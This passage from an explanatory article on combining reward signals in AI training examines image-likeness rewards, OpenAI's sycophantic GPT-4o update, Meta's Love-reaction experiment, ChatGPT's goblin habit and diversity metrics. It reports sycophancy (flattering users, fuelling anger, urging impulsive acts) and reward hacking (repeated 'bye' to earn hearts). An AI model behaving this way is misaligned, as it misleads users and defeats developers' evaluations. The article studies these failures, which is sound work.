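Rewarding face likeness alone gave the best likeness but the worst pictures. Borse and colleagues chose the last row as the best balance. Likeness was very sensitive to the weights in this range. It fell by nearly half from the last row to the third, as the face weight dropped from 0.3 to 0.2 and the HPSv3 weight rose from 0.4 to 0.6.

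Another remedy is to compare the output with a different photo of the same person. A pasted face then loses its advantage, because the second photo has a different pose and expression. *AnyPhoto* uses this comparison as its main identity score and also measures whether an output is closer to the input photo than to the second one. For example, on a benchmark with second photos, the images from Borse and colleagues scored 54.3 for similarity to the input photos and 36.5 for similarity to the second photos. Using this comparison as a training reward requires at least two photos of each subject, which large datasets often lack.

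*Visual Jev Rewards* (2026) replaces the embedding comparison with a fixed list of questions about each image. A language model writes the questions before training, a separate verifier answers them for every new image, and GRPO receives one combined score. If the questions cover both whether the dog has the right markings and whether it is swimming, a pasted copy of the reference can't get the full score. If every question counts equally, the number of questions about likeness and the number about the prompt determine how much weight each gets.

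## Evidence from deployed systems and human judges

Unlike laboratory experiments, released products have large numbers of real users and are trained with the reward mixtures that companies use. But developers rarely publish their reward weights or train a second model that differs in only one reward. Outsiders can often see that a released model has a recurring flaw, but they usually can't tell how much each reward contributed to it.

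### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

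In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave more detail on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

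Adding reward terms can weaken an existing term's influence even if its coefficient stays the same. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.30 below a frank one on the primary reward. After weighting, one new term gives the flattering answer 0.20 more than the frank one, and another gives it 0.15 more. With either new term alone, the frank answer still scores higher overall. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.05, so testing the terms separately would miss the problem.

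GRPO's standardisation of the total reward could weaken the old term further, but OpenAI didn't say which algorithm it used.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests. In a small A/B test, which gave different versions of the model to different users, those who tried the update seemed to like it. No pre-release evaluation specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive user results.

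OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the new reward came from the same kind of data. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery could therefore do well on both the reward and the tests. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.

The episode shows that a reward mixture can produce a bad model even when each addition looks useful. We can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the user ratings, because OpenAI published no reward weights or ablation and described its explanation as an early assessment. Testing every combination of the three changes it named would have required eight models.

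### A live test with published weights

Meta tested a similar reward with much better controls. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart, which they call a Love reaction. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, weighting helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three, and Love at 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

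The training method was CRRAFT, not PPO or GRPO. For each prompt, it sampled four responses and trained the model on the selected one, with a KL penalty. Each reward had its own set of prompts.

Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each. The helpfulness column comes from a reward model, and the other results come from the models' responses and users' reactions.

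| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model had learned to say goodbye because, like the short guesses in the mathematics experiments, it was an easy way to earn the added reward. In the reward model's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because users often left one at the end of a pleasant conversation. With the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

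Han and colleagues saw visible reward hacking only at a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0.1 had already produced about 62% of the total rise in the use of "bye", but only 35% of the total gain in Love reactions. Both versions trained on Love also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A designer who looked only for obviously repetitive conversations could therefore choose a weight that already changes the model's behaviour.

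Love reactions rose by a large percentage, but the absolute gains were small. Users left hearts on about 0.1% of messages, so a million prompts would bring about 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,097 at the middle weight and 1,280 at the highest. The 95% confidence interval for the gain at the middle weight is about 1% to 19%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though one user can send many.

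The reward model had looked very reliable before training. Across ten earlier chatbot versions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions among real users. None of those versions had been directly optimised for Love reactions, so this test didn't cover what would happen once a policy was trained to raise the score.

Adding the Love reward also reduced the relative weight of the other two rewards. At a Love weight of 0.3, helpfulness fell from 70% to 54% of the total weight, and safety from 30% to 23%. Han and colleagues suggest giving the Love reward only when helpfulness is high, which would be a quality gate, but they didn't test it.

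### Goblins in ChatGPT

A later incident shows that a reward can affect conversations where it was never applied. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) investigates why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

The model mentioned goblins most often when users had chosen a personality called Nerdy. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in all other responses. Its instructions asked for playful language, and OpenAI had also trained the model with a reward for following that style.

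OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher. This is more direct evidence than OpenAI gave for GPT-4o, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the words, because outputs that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness.

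During training, creature mentions also rose in samples without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion as in samples with them. The reward applied only to the Nerdy samples, but the same network produced both. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for later training. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, and its training examples contained many mentions of them.

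OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. It didn't publish the reward's weight or a comparison that separated the effects of these changes.

A diversity term that compares answers to the same prompt would do little to prevent this kind of habit. If a word appears in one answer in 50, at least two answers in a group of eight will contain it about 1% of the time, so the repetition becomes obvious only across many prompts.

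### Similar answers within and between released models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for sameness across more than 70 language models, 25 of which appear in the main results. They collected 26,070 open-ended questions from real conversations with chatbots, chose 100 of them, and had each model answer each question 50 times.

Similarity here is the cosine between the embeddings of two answers. The average similarity of a single model's answers to the same question was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

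The answers are less alike than the raw numbers suggest, because answers to one question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured how similar two answers are when they express different ideas. They used answers from 43 of the original models and identified different ideas with a clustering algorithm and, separately, with labels from another language model.

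| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same question, different ideas (language-model labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same question, different ideas (clustering) | 0.72 | 32% |

In the original study, 61% of same-question pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is still two to three times the rate for different ideas, so some sameness remains after the correction. It is unclear how much of this sameness is unusual, because neither study has human answers to the same questions. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

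In the best-known example, 25 models strongly favoured rivers when they wrote metaphors about time. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 of the answers and found a river in 90.2% of them but weaving in only 3.3%. This corrects the original study, in which Jiang and colleagues saw two main groups, one about rivers and the other about weavers. The models also produced many rare alternatives, which a diversity reward could reinforce.

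#### Why this doesn't isolate reinforcement learning

Comparing released models can't show which stage of training made them alike. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open and mention shared data and contamination from text written by other models as possible causes. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that reproduced human writing perfectly might favour that metaphor too.

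Sampling settings can also hide variety that a model still has. The study used top-p sampling at 0.9, which excludes the least likely tokens, which together hold up to about 10% of the probability at each step. An unusual opening word with a 5% chance might therefore never appear.

To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers have to compare a model before and after that stage, as in the earlier experiment where quality-only GRPO cut the number of distinct answers by more than half. A model could also lose variety without any reinforcement learning of its own if a developer trains it on the outputs of a model that has already lost variety.

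### Where quality scores and people part ways

Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgments. For each of 50 questions, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of answers. The researchers compared these judgments with the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to the answers, and with scores from six reward models and four language models acting as judges.

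All three kinds of score tracked the average human rating less well when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. This matters for open-ended tasks, where many answers may be about equally good and training can greatly magnify small scoring errors.

The weaker correlation is partly a statistical effect. Suppose a reward model's scores correlate at 0.50 with human ratings across all answers. In a subset where the human ratings have half the spread but the model's errors are just as large, the correlation falls to 0.28. It falls because the answers differ less in their ratings, not because the reward model is less accurate. Disagreement among raters also lowers the correlation, because an average of 25 ratings is less precise when the ratings vary widely.

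Averages also hide disagreement among raters. If half the raters give an answer 5 and the other half give it 1, it has the same mean as a bland answer that everyone rates 3. A quality term trained on averages would score the two answers the same, although a system that offers several answers might benefit from including the divisive one.

### Why scores for single outputs miss collapse

Even a perfectly accurate quality score can't show that a policy has lost its variety. Suppose ten different answers to a question all have a quality of 0.9. A policy that uses all ten equally and a policy that always writes the same one both score 0.9 on every output, so no statistic calculated from those scores can distinguish them.

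Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, applies this argument to training dashboards, where reward can rise and the KL divergence can level off while the policy collapses. The same KL divergence can result from a complete loss of variety or from a large gain in accuracy with no loss of variety among the right answers. If the starting model writes the ten good answers equally often, collapsing onto one of them gives a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3. A starting model that is right 10% of the time reaches the same divergence if training removes all its wrong answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the right ones.

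Bajaj makes an argument but runs no experiment. The main numerical example comes from *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026). Pandey simulated the data and held accuracy between 0.86 and 0.88 by design. Bajaj cites the example as empirical evidence that accuracy can stay flat while diversity falls by a factor of 6.5, but it only illustrates the problem and doesn't show how often it happens in real products.

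The simulation shows how a diversity score can hide a loss of variety. The number of output categories fell from 20 in the first week to 8 in the fourth and 3 in the fifth, but the entropy score went from 0.965 to 0.973 and then 0.867. The score stayed high because Pandey's figures divide entropy by the highest value possible for the categories still in use. Dividing by the highest value for the original 20 categories would have given about 0.68 in the fourth week and 0.32 in the fifth, so a diversity monitor needs a fixed baseline to detect this kind of loss.

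### Do diversity scores match people's judgments?

A diversity score is useful only if it agrees reasonably well with what people regard as different. Tevet and Berant tested this for text in 2021. According to Schaeffer and colleagues' summary, cosine similarity between sentence embeddings was the best automatic measure of variety in content, but it was less reliable than human raters. It also did worse on texts chosen so that differences in wording gave no clue to differences in content, so some of its apparent sensitivity to content came from the wording.

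Classifiers trained on human labels address the question more directly. NoveltyBench's classifier has an AUC of 0.81. Given one pair of answers people consider equivalent and one pair they consider different, it ranks the two pairs correctly about 81% of the time. That is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but a policy trained with this classifier as its reward could still exploit its many mistakes.

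Schaeffer and colleagues show that two diversity measures can diverge widely on the same texts. They asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, using either a plain request or one of five that encouraged originality. When they told the models to act as a poet with startling imagery, the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the embeddings spread across, rose from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance.

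The count of ideas also has problems, because the language model that assigned the labels couldn't classify 20% of the answers to the plain request and 39% to 45% of those to the most effective rewordings. Among the answers it could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%. So the rewording probably added some variety in content, but much less than the embedding measure suggests.

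Answers that list several metaphors create another difficulty. Of 750 answers to the plain request about time, 132 offered several metaphors instead of one. Counting every metaphor gave an effective number of 6.23, while counting only the answers with a single metaphor gave 1.86. If every metaphor counts, a policy could score 6 by writing the same list of six metaphors every time, even though a user who asked again would get the same answer.

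For images, DreamSim reflects human judgments of similarity, but averaging its distances over a set can still miss repetition, as mean pairwise distance did in the earlier example of two repeated texts. A direct test would be to have people rate the variety of whole sets and check which automatic score best matches their ratings. Some sets should come from policies trained on each score, since these are the most likely to contain outputs that exploit it.
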